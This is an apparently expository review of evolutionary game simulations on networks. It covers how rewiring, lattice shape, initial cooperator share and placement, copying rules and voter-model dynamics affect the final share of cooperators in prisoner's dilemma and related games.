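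Sparse networks also stabilized the share of cooperators when links changed more slowly. When only 5 percent of steps were link updates and half the population initially cooperated, the fully mixed theory predicts endless swings between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. In the fully mixed simulations, one strategy died out within the first cycle. On the random regular graph of degree 4 and on the square lattice, the swings faded and the share of cooperators settled at about 57 percent.

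## What a few long-range links change

In the stag hunt, Roca and colleagues found far more cooperation on the eight-neighbour lattice than on random regular graphs of the same degree. Rewiring every link of the lattice turns it into such a graph, so most of the extra cooperation must disappear at some point as more links are rewired. But rewiring shortens the distances between nodes long before it removes much of the clustering.

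### Distances fall first, clustering later

A triangle of linked players stays intact only if none of its three links is rewired. Rewiring a fraction p of the links therefore reduces clustering to about (1 − p)³ of its original value. *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property* (Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula.

| Links rewired | Clustering that remains |
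|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 13% |

Rewiring a few links is enough to shorten the distances between players. In a population of 3,600 players with eight neighbours each, two players are on average about 225 steps apart on a ring, 20 on a square lattice and 4 on a random network. Rewiring 1 percent of the links moves 144 of them, which gives the ring one shortcut for every 25 players. Most players are then within a few steps of a shortcut.

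Roca's group used this difference to isolate the effect of shorter distances. They reshuffled 1 percent of the links in their lattice, about 400 out of 40,000, and compared the resulting network with the intact lattice for 1,681 combinations of S and T. They ran each combination 100 times, always starting with 50 percent cooperators. They repeated the comparison for four copying rules: copy-the-best, proportional imitation, a version of proportional imitation in which a player checks all its neighbours at once, and the Moran rule, in which a player picks a strategy from its neighbours and itself with chances that rise in proportion to payoff.

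Under all four rules, the final shares on the two networks were almost identical. Other amounts of reshuffling gave very similar results as long as clustering stayed high. But the populations settled sooner on the small-world network, which Roca's group attributed to the shorter distances.

Segovia-Martin also ran his simulations on an intact eight-neighbour lattice, where cooperation stayed high up to about T = 1.55. On his random regular graph, it had fallen to 19 percent by T = 1.45. The two networks differ in both distance and clustering. Since shorter distances alone made almost no difference in Roca's simulations, cooperation probably fell because the random graph lacks the triangles that make compact groups possible.

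How fast cooperators spread can still affect the measured final share if a run stops too early. At T = 1.65, Segovia-Martin's lattice had 21 percent cooperators after about 100 rounds, but dozens of groups were still growing. A network with shortcuts could look better for cooperation at that moment only because cooperators had spread faster.

### Trading cooperators for speed

In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2024, first published in 2003), Masuda and Aihara measured both speed and the final share of cooperators. They placed 3,600 players on a ring or a square lattice, gave each eight neighbours, and rewired links without changing anyone's degree. The players used copy-the-best with S = 0.

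No matter how many links the researchers rewired, nearly everyone ended up cooperating when T was low and nobody did when T was high. Rewiring only made these outcomes happen sooner. But between about T = 1.3 and T = 2.3, the final share of cooperators depended strongly on the rewiring.

In this middle range, they followed populations at T = 1.7 from a 50 percent start, with 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 80 percent of the links rewired. More rewiring made the population settle faster but left fewer cooperators. No amount of rewiring gave both the final share of the intact network and the speed of a random one, but a small amount came close, with slightly fewer cooperators and much faster settling. The gain in speed was greater on the ring, where distances start out longer and rewiring can shorten them more.

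These values of T are not directly comparable with those of Segovia-Martin, who found almost no cooperators on the same kind of lattice at T = 1.7. The likely reason is that Masuda and Aihara's players also play one game against themselves, as in Nowak and May's original study. This game gives a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing. Masuda and Aihara do not mention this extra game, but their lattice enters a new regime at T = 1.8, or 9/5, and a cooperator with eight neighbours can earn 9 points only by playing itself.

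They also tried starting with 1 percent cooperators, arranged on the ring in four groups of nine, and got similar results. With self-play, the payoffs let each end of a group advance by two players per round, so the four groups need at least 220 rounds to fill an intact ring.

A shortcut speeds up the spread of cooperation by starting a new group of cooperators. Suppose it links a high-scoring cooperator to a defector far away. The defector copies the cooperator and then earns 2 points, one from the shortcut and one from playing itself. The defectors around this new cooperator earn 1.7, so they copy it in the next round. Without self-play, it would earn only 1 point and remain the only cooperator there.

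### Why rings are more sensitive than lattices

Abramson and Kuperman found in *Social games in a social network* that a moderate amount of rewiring can be worse for cooperation than either very little or a lot. They used rings of 1,000 players, copy-the-best with S = 0, and an initial share of 50 percent cooperators. They also switched one random player's strategy after every round to keep the population from freezing.

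With an average of four neighbours and T = 1.2, nearly 40 percent of players defected when 10 percent of the links were rewired, compared with about 20 percent on more regular or more random networks. With six neighbours, the small world had slightly fewer defectors than the other networks, and with eight it had slightly more. With ten or more, the small world had neither a peak nor a dip in defection.

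Abramson and Kuperman's rewiring made degrees unequal, which can itself affect cooperation. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, Fu, Liu and Wang found the most cooperation when degrees varied by an intermediate amount. But unequal degrees cannot be the whole explanation. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman kept all degrees equal in *The topological issues of cooperation*, and a very small amount of rewiring still sharply reduced the final share of cooperators on rings that started with 50 percent. Networks made from rings also ended with fewer cooperators than equally clustered networks made from lattices.

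They explain this by the shape of the ring. A group of cooperators there can grow only at its two ends, so a few rewired links can stop it. In the earlier example of a ring with two neighbours on each side, T = 1.2, S = 0 and no self-play, a long run of cooperators normally grows because the first defector beyond it earns 2.4 and copies a cooperator who earns 3.

If one of this defector's other links leads to a distant cooperator instead, it earns 3.6 and keeps defecting. The next defector along is linked to this high earner, so it doesn't switch either. The cooperators at the end of the run keep cooperating because a player behind them earns 4. The border therefore doesn't move, whereas on a lattice the cooperators could spread around this point.

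Blocked borders should make the initial share matter more. One growing group can eventually convert nearly everyone on an intact ring, but on a rewired ring each group fills only the stretch between the two nearest blocking players, so the final share depends on how many groups there are at the start. With much more rewiring, the network no longer resembles a ring, and groups can grow in other directions.

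Long-range links also change the outcome on rings when players use the Fermi rule. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks* (2007), Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki simulated rings of 100,000 to a million players with four neighbours each. On an intact ring with noise K above about 0.15, the population ended in full cooperation or full defection, depending on T. When they added long-range links equal in number to 2 percent of the original links, cooperators and defectors could coexist over a range of T at every noise level studied, and adding more links widened that range. Pereira and colleagues likewise found more coexistence as they rewired rings with four or sixteen neighbours per player.

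A game played in groups gives a less favourable result for small worlds. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), players contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared out. The rewired ring needed a multiplier of at least 4 to reach a level of cooperation similar to what the intact ring reached with a lower multiplier.

### When cooperation grows on a grid but not on a small world

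Hofmann and colleagues seem to contradict Roca's group. They found that under copy-the-best, cooperation grew on grids from initial shares of about 30 percent and on scale-free networks from just above that, but not on small-world or random networks. They counted cooperation as growing only if the final share was higher than the initial share, so a population that starts with 50 percent cooperators and ends with 48 percent counts as a failure.

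That is roughly what happened on their small-world networks. The final share of cooperators was usually slightly below the initial share, and sometimes slightly above it when the initial share was near the middle of the range. The curve of final share against initial share therefore stayed close to the diagonal, even though players always copied the highest earner. Blocked borders would produce this kind of dependence on the initial share.

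Hofmann and colleagues built their small world from a ring with four neighbours per player and rewired 20 percent of the links, which left a clustering of about 0.27. Their grid also had four neighbours per player but no clustering. They suggest that the small world's triangles and shortcuts help defectors. In their example, adding one link to a small piece of grid changes the outcome from 84 percent cooperation to complete defection. But the new link also gives a defector an extra cooperating neighbour, raising its payoff from 2.5 to 3.7, so the example does not isolate the effect of clustering.

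The payoffs at a straight border suggest a simpler reason for the difference. In this study, T was 1.2 and a defector earned 0.1 from another defector.

| | Defector at the border earns | With one more cooperating neighbour | Best cooperator it can copy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Ring | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3 |

On the grid, a defector at the border has one cooperating neighbour and will switch to cooperating even if it gains a second. On the ring, a defector at the border already has two, and a shortcut to a third is enough to keep it defecting. Such shortcuts are common when a fifth of the links are rewired.

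A 30 percent start is needed on the grid for a different reason. Hofmann and colleagues note that a two-by-two square of cooperators is enough for cooperation to begin spreading. With 750 players placed at random, a 10 percent start would produce about 0.08 such squares on average, and a 30 percent start about 6.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Roca's group rewired 1 percent of the links in a two-dimensional lattice with eight neighbours per player, which kept almost all of its triangles. Hofmann and colleagues compared a grid with a heavily rewired ring, so they changed the shape of the network as well as its long-range links. Their random networks, where players have many more neighbours, differ even more from the grid.

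#### Other ways of copying on the same networks

Hofmann and colleagues found that cooperation did not grow under proportional imitation on grids, small-world networks or random networks. A different rule produced a threshold on every network. Under this rule, each player adds up the payoffs of all the cooperators in its neighbourhood, including itself if it cooperates, does the same for the defectors, and adopts the strategy with the higher total.

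This rule favours whichever strategy is more common. If a share x of the players cooperate everywhere, a cooperator earns x per link and a defector earns 1.2x + 0.1(1 − x). Cooperation has the higher total if

x² > (1 − x)[1.2x + 0.1(1 − x)],

which requires x to be above 0.56. In the simulations, the threshold lay between 0.55 and 0.65 on all four types of network, so the arrangement of the links hardly mattered.

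When players copied the strategy with the higher total payoff only with a certain probability, the threshold on the small-world network fell to about 20 percent, and populations reached full cooperation from fairly low initial shares of cooperators. Hofmann and colleagues also tested win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player changes strategy whenever its own payoff falls. This rule is not imitation, and on each type of network it led to the same final share of cooperators whatever the initial share.

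### The same rewiring from different starts

Most comparisons between small worlds and other networks say little about the initial-final curve, because they use only one initial share for each setting.

| Study | Network before rewiring | Neighbours | Initial shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | lattice | 8 | 50% on the small world |
| Masuda and Aihara | ring, lattice | 8 | 1% to 99.5%, but not varied systematically |
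| Abramson and Kuperman | ring | 4 to 10 | 50% |
| Hofmann and colleagues | ring | 4 | 10% to 90% |
| Kuperman and Risau-Gusman | ring, lattice | 4 to 8 | 10% and 50% |

Masuda and Aihara used very different initial shares, but they mostly changed T at the same time. For example, they used 10 percent at T = 1.1 and 99.5 percent at T = 3. When they used 1 percent at T = 1.7, they also changed the placement of the cooperators. Zappalà and colleagues varied the initial share from 1 to 99 percent in the capital-sharing game, but their four-neighbour lattice had no clustering, so long-range links could not reduce it.

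Kuperman and Risau-Gusman varied both the initial share of cooperators and the amount of clustering, and found that the effect of disorder can reverse. When 50 percent of players started as cooperators, the ordered networks always ended with more cooperators than the completely random ones. When 10 percent started as cooperators and each player had six or eight neighbours, cooperators survived in more runs on the random networks. In the runs where cooperators survived, their final share was again higher on the ordered networks.

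The reversal fits the seed sizes given earlier, which were three linked cooperators on a random network and four in a square on the eight-neighbour lattice. From a 50 percent start, both networks have plenty of seeds, so it matters more that seeds grow better on the lattice. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found a similar reversal on rings with eight neighbours per player when copying involved chance, though at 50 percent the ordered networks did better only up to about T = 1.15.

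## When more initial cooperators leave fewer at the end, and why placement matters

Starting with more cooperators can also leave fewer at the end. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) found that in a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, populations that started with about 15 percent cooperators ended with more of them than populations that started with 85 percent.

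The lattice had 10,000 players with four neighbours each, who all used the copy-the-best rule at the same time. Shigaki and colleagues ran each setting for 100,000 rounds and averaged up to 100 runs. They varied the temptation and the risk together, by setting T to 1 + r and S to −r, and looked most closely at r = 0.2. With T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, the payoffs are:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
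|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| A defector earns | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The final share of cooperators was highest when the initial share was about 15 percent, and cooperators then took over nearly the whole lattice. Most runs with a lower initial share ended with no cooperators. Cooperators survived in every run with a higher initial share, but always alongside defectors and in smaller numbers than at the peak.

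### Most cooperators vanish, then the survivors spread

Shigaki and colleagues divide a run into an "enduring" period, when the number of cooperators falls quickly, and an "expanding" period, when the surviving groups of cooperators grow.

When 15 percent of players start as cooperators, about 89 percent of those cooperators have at most one cooperating neighbour. They therefore earn at most 0.4 points, while every defector next to a cooperator earns at least 1.2, so most of these scattered cooperators defect almost at once.

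A two-by-two square of cooperators can grow, as on the grid of Hofmann and colleagues, because each member earns 1.6 and the defectors around it earn only 1.2 if they touch no other cooperators. On average, 10,000 players contain about five such squares when 15 percent start as cooperators, one at 10 percent and 0.06 at 5 percent. Some other shapes can grow too, such as a row of four, but they become rare just as quickly as the initial share falls. This is probably why runs with lower initial shares usually end in full defection.

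How far a group spreads depends on the direction of its borders. On a straight border, cooperators earn 2.8 and the defectors opposite earn 1.2, so the border advances one row per round. A diagonal border, which runs in steps, doesn't move. Each cooperator there has two cooperating neighbours and earns 1.6, while each defector also has two and earns 2.4. The defectors don't switch because they earn more than the cooperators next to them, and the cooperators don't switch because they have a neighbour behind them earning 4.

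### How groups of cooperators block one another

Shigaki and colleagues concluded from pictures of their runs that when the initial share of cooperators is high, the many groups of cooperators that survive obstruct each other and leave defectors between them. They did not trace this to the payoffs, but the table suggests how it happens.

When two growing groups meet, their diagonal borders can enclose a V-shaped pocket of defectors. A single defector at the point of the V has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.6. No cooperator next to a defector can earn more than 2.8, so this defector never switches and the pocket remains. Two defectors side by side at the point earn only 2.4 each, so they copy the cooperators behind them, who earn 2.8, and the pocket fills row by row. With more groups, borders meet in more places and leave more pockets that never fill.

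A high initial share of cooperators also leaves many isolated defectors. At 85 percent, about 780 of the 10,000 players are defectors with four cooperating neighbours. Each earns 4.8, so its four neighbours copy it, producing a cross of five defectors. The four outer defectors then earn 3.6 each and keep defecting. The cooperators around the cross keep cooperating because each has a neighbour further out who earns 4. If no other defectors are nearby, the cross is permanent.

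The same arithmetic applies at the right-hand end of the curve. A population with 99 percent cooperators contains about 96 isolated defectors. If each turns into a cross, about 95 percent of the players still cooperate at the end, so the final share must rise again as the initial share approaches 100 percent.

At 85 percent, the crosses are too numerous to stay separate, and they cut the cooperators into pieces. This fits the measurements by Shigaki and colleagues, in which groups of cooperators from an 85 percent start became smaller and more numerous during the enduring period, then larger and fewer as they expanded. From a 15 percent start, the average group grew and the number of groups fell throughout.

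### The same game from higher starts

Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated the same game on a lattice of 1,600 players. They set the payoffs at 3 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for mutual defection, 3.5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Subtracting 0.5 from each and dividing by 2.5 gives T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. Cooperators ended up in the majority whether they started at 50, 75 or 90 percent of the players, and their final share depended only weakly on their initial share. Most of the fall that Shigaki and colleagues found therefore probably occurs between initial shares of 15 and 50 percent.

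Schweitzer and colleagues also started a run with a single three-by-three block of cooperators, which grew to 52 percent of the lattice and stopped. The diagonal borders can explain this. The block grows into a diamond, and because the lattice's opposite edges join, the diamond covers about half the players when its corners touch. Having few groups is therefore not enough for nearly full cooperation. Cooperators must also fill some of the pockets between groups, and the symmetry of a single block prevents this.

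The final share fell more clearly as the initial share rose in a variant where players also earn points from people further away. Each player there plays twice with each of its four nearest and four diagonal neighbours, and once with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line, but still copies only the nearest four. From a 50 percent start, cooperators almost disappeared within three rounds and then recovered to 95 percent. From 75 and 90 percent, they ended with smaller shares, split into more separate areas. Lower initial shares led to higher final shares if cooperators survived, but made them more likely to die out in the first few rounds.

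In a harsher game, equivalent to T = 1.75 and S = −0.5, cooperators survived only in small groups with some distance between them. If two groups are very close, a defector between them can have four cooperating neighbours, and its high payoff then leads those neighbours to defect.

Shigaki and colleagues found that starting with more cooperators left fewer at the end mainly when r was below 0.3, and most strongly on the four-neighbour lattice. On random regular graphs and scale-free networks, a higher initial share usually left more cooperators at the end. They attribute this to cooperators being more likely to occupy the best-connected positions, but on a random regular graph everyone has the same number of neighbours.

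A likelier reason there is that groups of cooperators usually stop growing once they form a star, so they rarely block one another. The final share therefore depends mostly on how many groups survive the first rounds.

### When players can change their links

An intermediate initial share also did best in a model where players gain links during the game. *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) started from a four-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players who used the Fermi rule with S = 0. After every round, the model added three links, favouring players with high payoffs. A player who earned 4 was about 400 times as likely to receive a link as one who earned nothing.

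They compared initial shares of 20, 60 and 80 percent. Cooperation could survive even from 20 percent, but from 60 percent the population reached full cooperation over a much wider range of T. Cooperation did worse from 80 percent than from 60. Because they tested only three initial shares, the best one could lie almost anywhere between 20 and 80 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that defectors thrive when they have many cooperators to exploit, but they think the effect needs more research. A successful defector loses its income once its neighbours copy it, but a higher initial share of cooperators might delay this loss. In a random arrangement, the average defector earns T times as much as the average cooperator whatever the initial share, so an early advantage in gaining links does not explain the result by itself.

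*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2018) studies cooperators who can leave defectors. It uses Erdős–Rényi graphs of 1,000 players with a mean degree of 10. A cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator and nothing from a defector, while a defector earns 1 + u from a cooperator and u from another defector.

Each step starts with a randomly chosen link between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, one of the two players copies the other under the Fermi rule. Otherwise the cooperator drops the link and forms a new one with a random player. The run ends when no links between cooperators and defectors remain.

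When the initial share of cooperators was below a threshold, none were left at the end. At the threshold, the final share jumped above zero, and it then rose slowly as the initial share increased. The threshold depends on u and w. When w is zero, nobody copies anyone, so the final share equals the initial share. Starting from 50 percent cooperators, cooperation died out when w reached about 0.4 if u was 0.2, and about 0.1 if u was 0.8.

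The threshold may exist because cooperators need to gain enough cooperating partners before copying eliminates them, and they do this faster when there are more of them. A cooperator who drops a defector gives up a link that earned it nothing. Its new partner is a random player, so the chance of finding a cooperator is about equal to their current share. The move therefore earns the cooperator an extra point per round about four times in five when 80 percent of the population cooperates, but only about one time in five when 20 percent does.

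On a fixed network, cooperators and defectors who coexist usually remain neighbours, so the payoffs along their borders still matter. In Lee and colleagues' model, they end up in separate parts of the network, and the share of cooperators stops changing once the last link between the two groups disappears. In a variant where defectors can also leave one another, some runs ended with every defector isolated.

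Players can change the game instead of their links, as in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023). In that model, about half the players must cooperate at the start for cooperators to end up in the majority.

### The same number of cooperators in different places

In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang varied both how many players cooperate at the start and which ones. They used scale-free networks of 3,000 players with a mean degree of 4, the Fermi rule with β = 8, and S = 0. For each initial share, they chose as cooperators either random players, the players with the most neighbours, or those with the fewest.

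| Where the cooperators start | What happened |
|---|---|
| On random players | high final shares in most settings, but large fluctuations when both T and the initial share of defectors were high |
| On the players with the most neighbours | high final shares at almost every T, even with few initial cooperators |
| On the players with the fewest neighbours | low final shares in most settings, and none left if defectors started above 50 percent |

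The 50 percent limit in the last row follows from how these networks grow. Each newcomer links to two existing players, who then have at least three neighbours each. No two players with only two neighbours can therefore be linked, except possibly among the founding players. Players with only two neighbours make up half of a large network of this kind. If all the cooperators are among them, no cooperator has a cooperating neighbour, so every cooperator earns zero, whatever the value of T. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the limit to the small number of links within the least-connected half.

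*To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (2024) reports a similar advantage for well-connected players in a trust game. The four strategies start with equal shares, and a strategy does better when the quarter of players with the most neighbours start with it.

It is not always best to place the initial cooperators among the best-connected players. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, simulated networks in which each player has a position on a circle and tends to link to players nearby, which creates many triangles. He always started with 50 percent cooperators and either scattered them at random, favoured players with many neighbours, or put them all on one stretch of the circle.

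With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, random placement left very few cooperators. Favouring well-connected players as initial cooperators led to a high final share only if degrees were very unequal. When degrees were less unequal and clustering was above about 0.5, cooperators did better if they started together on one stretch of the circle, because relatively few of their links led to defectors. In large networks, their final share came close to 50 percent, so they neither lost nor gained much.

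These groups needed more than about 1,000 players to survive. Splitting the same number of cooperators into more, smaller stretches lowered the final share. Kleineberg also tried groups whose members were connected but not close together on the circle, but these did no better than randomly placed cooperators.

Placement can matter just as much when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Take the game with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 again, on a 100-by-100 lattice whose opposite edges join, with exactly 5,000 cooperators. The payoffs imply three very different outcomes under copy-the-best:

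| Arrangement of the cooperators | Final share |
|---|---|
| Every second player, as on a chessboard | 0% |
| One band with diagonal borders | 50% |
| One band with straight borders | 100% |

On the chessboard, every cooperator earns −0.8 while its defecting neighbors earn 4.8, so all the cooperators switch to defection after one round. The diagonal borders between cooperators and defectors never move, but the straight borders advance one row per round on each side, and cooperators fill the lattice after 25 rounds.

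Random placement almost never produces such patterns among 10,000 players. Two random starts with the same share contain similar numbers of small groups and isolated defectors, unless the groups that can grow are very rare. So the initial share describes a random start fairly well on a lattice or a random regular graph.

The effect of an unusual arrangement can also fade if groups keep changing. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations of *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), a central block of cooperators gradually broke up and mixed with the defectors around it. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) describes a balance in which groups of cooperators constantly gain and lose players, so their shapes change but the total share of cooperators stays the same.

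On a scale-free network, two random starts with the same share of cooperators can differ greatly in how many cooperators hold the few positions that matter most. If 10 percent of players start as cooperators, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten best-connected players is one, however large the population is.

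## Copying that ignores payoffs, and chance in finite networks

If players copy one another without looking at payoffs, a short calculation gives the exact effect of where the cooperators start. The simplest rule of this kind is the voter model, which researchers also use to study the spread of opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen player adopts the strategy of a randomly chosen neighbour. The Fermi rule is similar when β is near zero, except that players copy only about half the time, which slows the process without changing its outcome.

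### The share that random copying preserves

On a network with unequal degrees, the expected share of cooperators can change even though nobody prefers cooperation or defection. The expected degree-weighted share, in which each player counts as many times as it has neighbours, stays constant. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) prove this in a few lines in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*.

Let xᵢ be 1 if player i cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let kᵢ be its degree. In a population of N, player i gets the next turn with probability 1/N and picks each of its neighbours with probability 1/kᵢ. Multiplying the expected change in xᵢ by kᵢ gives

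kᵢ × (expected change in xᵢ) = (1/N) × the sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all neighbours j of i.

The link between i and j contributes xⱼ − xᵢ to player i's sum and xᵢ − xⱼ to player j's. These two terms cancel when the sums are added over all players, so the expected degree-weighted share doesn't change.

A finite connected network eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors, so the degree-weighted share of cooperators ends at 1 or 0. The expected value of this share stays constant, so the chance of full cooperation equals its initial value. If all nodes have the same degree, this is the initial share of cooperators.

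A star with one cooperating hub and ten defecting leaves shows how large the difference can be. The hub has ten neighbours and each leaf has one, so the hub accounts for 10 of the 20 units of degree. The chance of full cooperation is therefore 1/2, even though only 1 player in 11 cooperates at the start. The leaves can copy only the hub, and the hub gets one turn in eleven, so several leaves usually copy the hub before it copies one of them. This assumes that players take turns. If all eleven updated at once, the hub and the leaves would swap strategies forever.

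Sood and colleagues also analysed two other ways of copying at random. They differ from the voter model only in who gets the turn, yet they lead to very different results on the star:

| Rule | Weight of each player | Chance of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A random player copies a random neighbour | degree | 1/2 |
| A random link is drawn, and one end copies the other | equal | 1/11 |
| A random player passes its strategy to a random neighbour | 1/degree | 1/101 |

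These differences average out when cooperators are placed at random, because every player then has the same chance p of starting as a cooperator, and the expected initial share is p under any of the three weightings. The average final share therefore equals the initial share on every connected network, including scale-free ones.

In the voter model, the chance of full cooperation can differ from the initial share of cooperators if their placement depends on degree. In the scale-free networks with a mean degree of 4 described earlier, half the players have only two neighbours each and account for a quarter of the total degree. The chance of full cooperation is 25 percent if only these players start as cooperators and 75 percent if only the other half do.

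However, a diagonal curve does not prove that players ignore payoffs. On the growing random tree, the share of naive altruists also ended near its initial value, although every player copied the richest neighbour.

### How long agreement takes

A simulation can easily stop before the players all agree. If N turns count as one round, a fully mixed population that starts with 50 percent cooperators takes N ln 2 rounds on average, or about 0.69N, to reach agreement.

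Sood and colleagues adapt this formula to random networks with unequal degrees by replacing N with N times the square of the mean degree, divided by the mean of the squared degrees. For an Erdős–Rényi graph with a mean degree of 4, the replacement value is 0.8N. Well-connected players speed up agreement because many others copy them.

Neighbours tend to become alike, so many turns change nothing, and the formula leaves this out. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) cites a result for random regular graphs of degree d, on which the rescaled time approaches (d − 1)/(d − 2). At degree 4, agreement therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as in a fully mixed population, or roughly 10,400 rounds with 10,000 players and a 50 percent start.

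The way this time grows with the population depends strongly on the network:

| Network | Rounds to agreement grow in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ring | N² |
| Square lattice | N ln N |
| Random regular or Erdős–Rényi graph | N |
| Scale-free, degree exponent 3 | N / ln N |
| Scale-free, degree exponent 2.5 | N^(2/3) |
| Star | does not grow |

The degree exponent describes how quickly well-connected players become rare, and a lower exponent means larger hubs. In one run by Sood's group with an exponent of 2.5 and 200,000 players, all players with above-average degree started with one strategy and everyone else started with the other. Within two rounds, each strategy was about as common among high-degree players as among low-degree ones. Agreement then took 1,742 rounds.

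On a ring, the borders between groups of players with the same strategy wander at random and disappear when they meet, so the groups keep growing. According to *Incomplete ordering of the voter model on small-world networks*, the shortcuts in a small-world network tend to hold these borders in place. In networks of 100,000 players, the fraction of links between players with different strategies fell and then settled at a level that depended on the amount of rewiring.

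*Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks* (2008) describes the same lack of complete agreement on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks in the limit of infinite size. Any finite network still reaches agreement through chance fluctuations. This takes about N² rounds on a ring of N nodes but only about N on a random network. Shortcuts should therefore bring a finite ring to agreement sooner, even though they stop its groups from growing steadily.

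### What an average of 40 percent can mean

If the average final share of cooperators is 40 percent, every run may have settled into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or 40 percent of the runs may have ended in full cooperation and the rest in full defection.

The voter model can look like either case, depending on when the simulation stops. For a random regular graph of degree 4, the variance of the share across runs after t rounds is approximately

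p(1 − p) × [1 − exp(−2t / 1.5N)],

where p is the initial share. With 10,000 players and a 40 percent start, this gives:

| Rounds | Average share | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 40% | 17 points |
| 10,000 | 40% | 42 points |
| 100,000 | 40% | 49 points |

In a stable mixture of the same size, the standard deviation would typically stay at about one percentage point or less. A study therefore has to report the running time and the spread across runs, preferably as a full distribution. It also has to report the network size, because many networks of 1,000 players reach agreement within 1,000 rounds, but very few networks of 100,000 do.

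The fraction of links between cooperators and defectors is also useful, because it is zero once a connected network has reached agreement and stays above zero in a mixture. Repeating the simulation on a larger network helps too. On a random regular graph, doubling the population roughly doubles the time to agreement under the voter model but makes a stable mixture last many times longer.

When every run ends in either full cooperation or full defection, it also takes many runs to estimate the average share of cooperators. If each run has a 40 percent chance of full cooperation, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. This is why Zappalà and colleagues needed 200 runs for naive altruists on the scale-free network.

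#### When each player cooperates only some of the time

An average of 40 percent can have a third meaning if each player can cooperate some of the time. In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) gave each player its own probability of cooperating, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the initial share was about 50 percent. Every ten rounds, players could copy a neighbour's probability. In most runs very few of the initial probabilities survived, and often only one did. A final share of 40 percent in one run could therefore mean that every player cooperates 40 percent of the time.

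Cimini and Sánchez compared several copying rules on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks of 1,000 players, on random networks whose links changed every round, and on two real communication networks. Under the voter model, the average share of cooperators stayed near its initial value on all of them, whatever the payoffs. The Fermi rule with a low β gave much the same result.

How low β must be depends on the number of neighbours. Cimini and Sánchez treat β = 0.5 as a case with few mistakes. Their artificial networks had a mean degree of 10, so total payoffs could easily differ by 5 points. At that difference, a player would copy the higher earner 92 percent of the time. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, β = 0.5 led to full defection on most networks.

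They averaged only ten runs per setting. If one randomly chosen probability survives in each run, the final share has a standard deviation of 29 points across runs, and the ten-run average has a standard error of about 9 points. The simulations alone are therefore fairly weak evidence that the average stays at 50 percent, but the conservation law predicts the same result.

### When payoffs matter slightly

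A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over the whole population. Under the voter model on a regular graph, cooperation has a fixation probability of n/N when n of the N players start as cooperators. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, calculated how this probability changes when payoffs slightly affect copying, for any starting arrangement.

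They used the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give a neighbour a benefit b, and defectors do nothing. Players update by the death-birth rule, with each neighbour's chance of being copied proportional to 1 + w × payoff. With w = 0, this is the voter model. For small w, degree k and randomly placed cooperators, the chance of full cooperation is approximately

n/N + w × n(N − n) / [2N(N − 1)] × [b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)].

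For 100 players of degree 4, half of them initially cooperators, with c = 1 and w = 0.001, setting b = 6 makes the last bracket 160 and the chance of full cooperation 52.0 percent. With b = 3, the bracket is −116 and the chance is 48.5 percent. Payoffs favour cooperation when b/c exceeds k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which is 4.26 here. This condition doesn't depend on the initial share, so the whole curve lies either slightly above or slightly below the diagonal.

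The deviation from the diagonal grows with the population. For larger networks, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance of full cooperation from an initial share p as

(1 − e^(−ap)) / (1 − e^(−a)), with a = w[b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)].

It agrees with the formula of Chen and colleagues when a is small. For b = 6 and the other settings unchanged:

| Initial share | 100 players | 1,000 players | 10,000 players |
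|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 21% | 86% |
| 30% | 32% | 52% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | over 99.9% |

The same small effect of payoffs gives a nearly diagonal curve with 100 players and an almost flat one with 10,000. The donation game has no threshold because neither strategy's advantage depends on how many players cooperate. A stag hunt on a large enough network would instead show the threshold given by the Ohtsuki–Nowak correction.

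#### Where the cooperators start

Chen and colleagues also give the critical b/c for each specific arrangement, using the links between cooperators and defectors and the mix of strategies around each player. On a ring of ten players, their formula gives:

| Starting arrangement | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| One cooperator | 2.67 |
| Three cooperators side by side | 2.35 |
| Three cooperators at least three steps apart | 3.00 |
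| Three cooperators placed at random | 2.67 |

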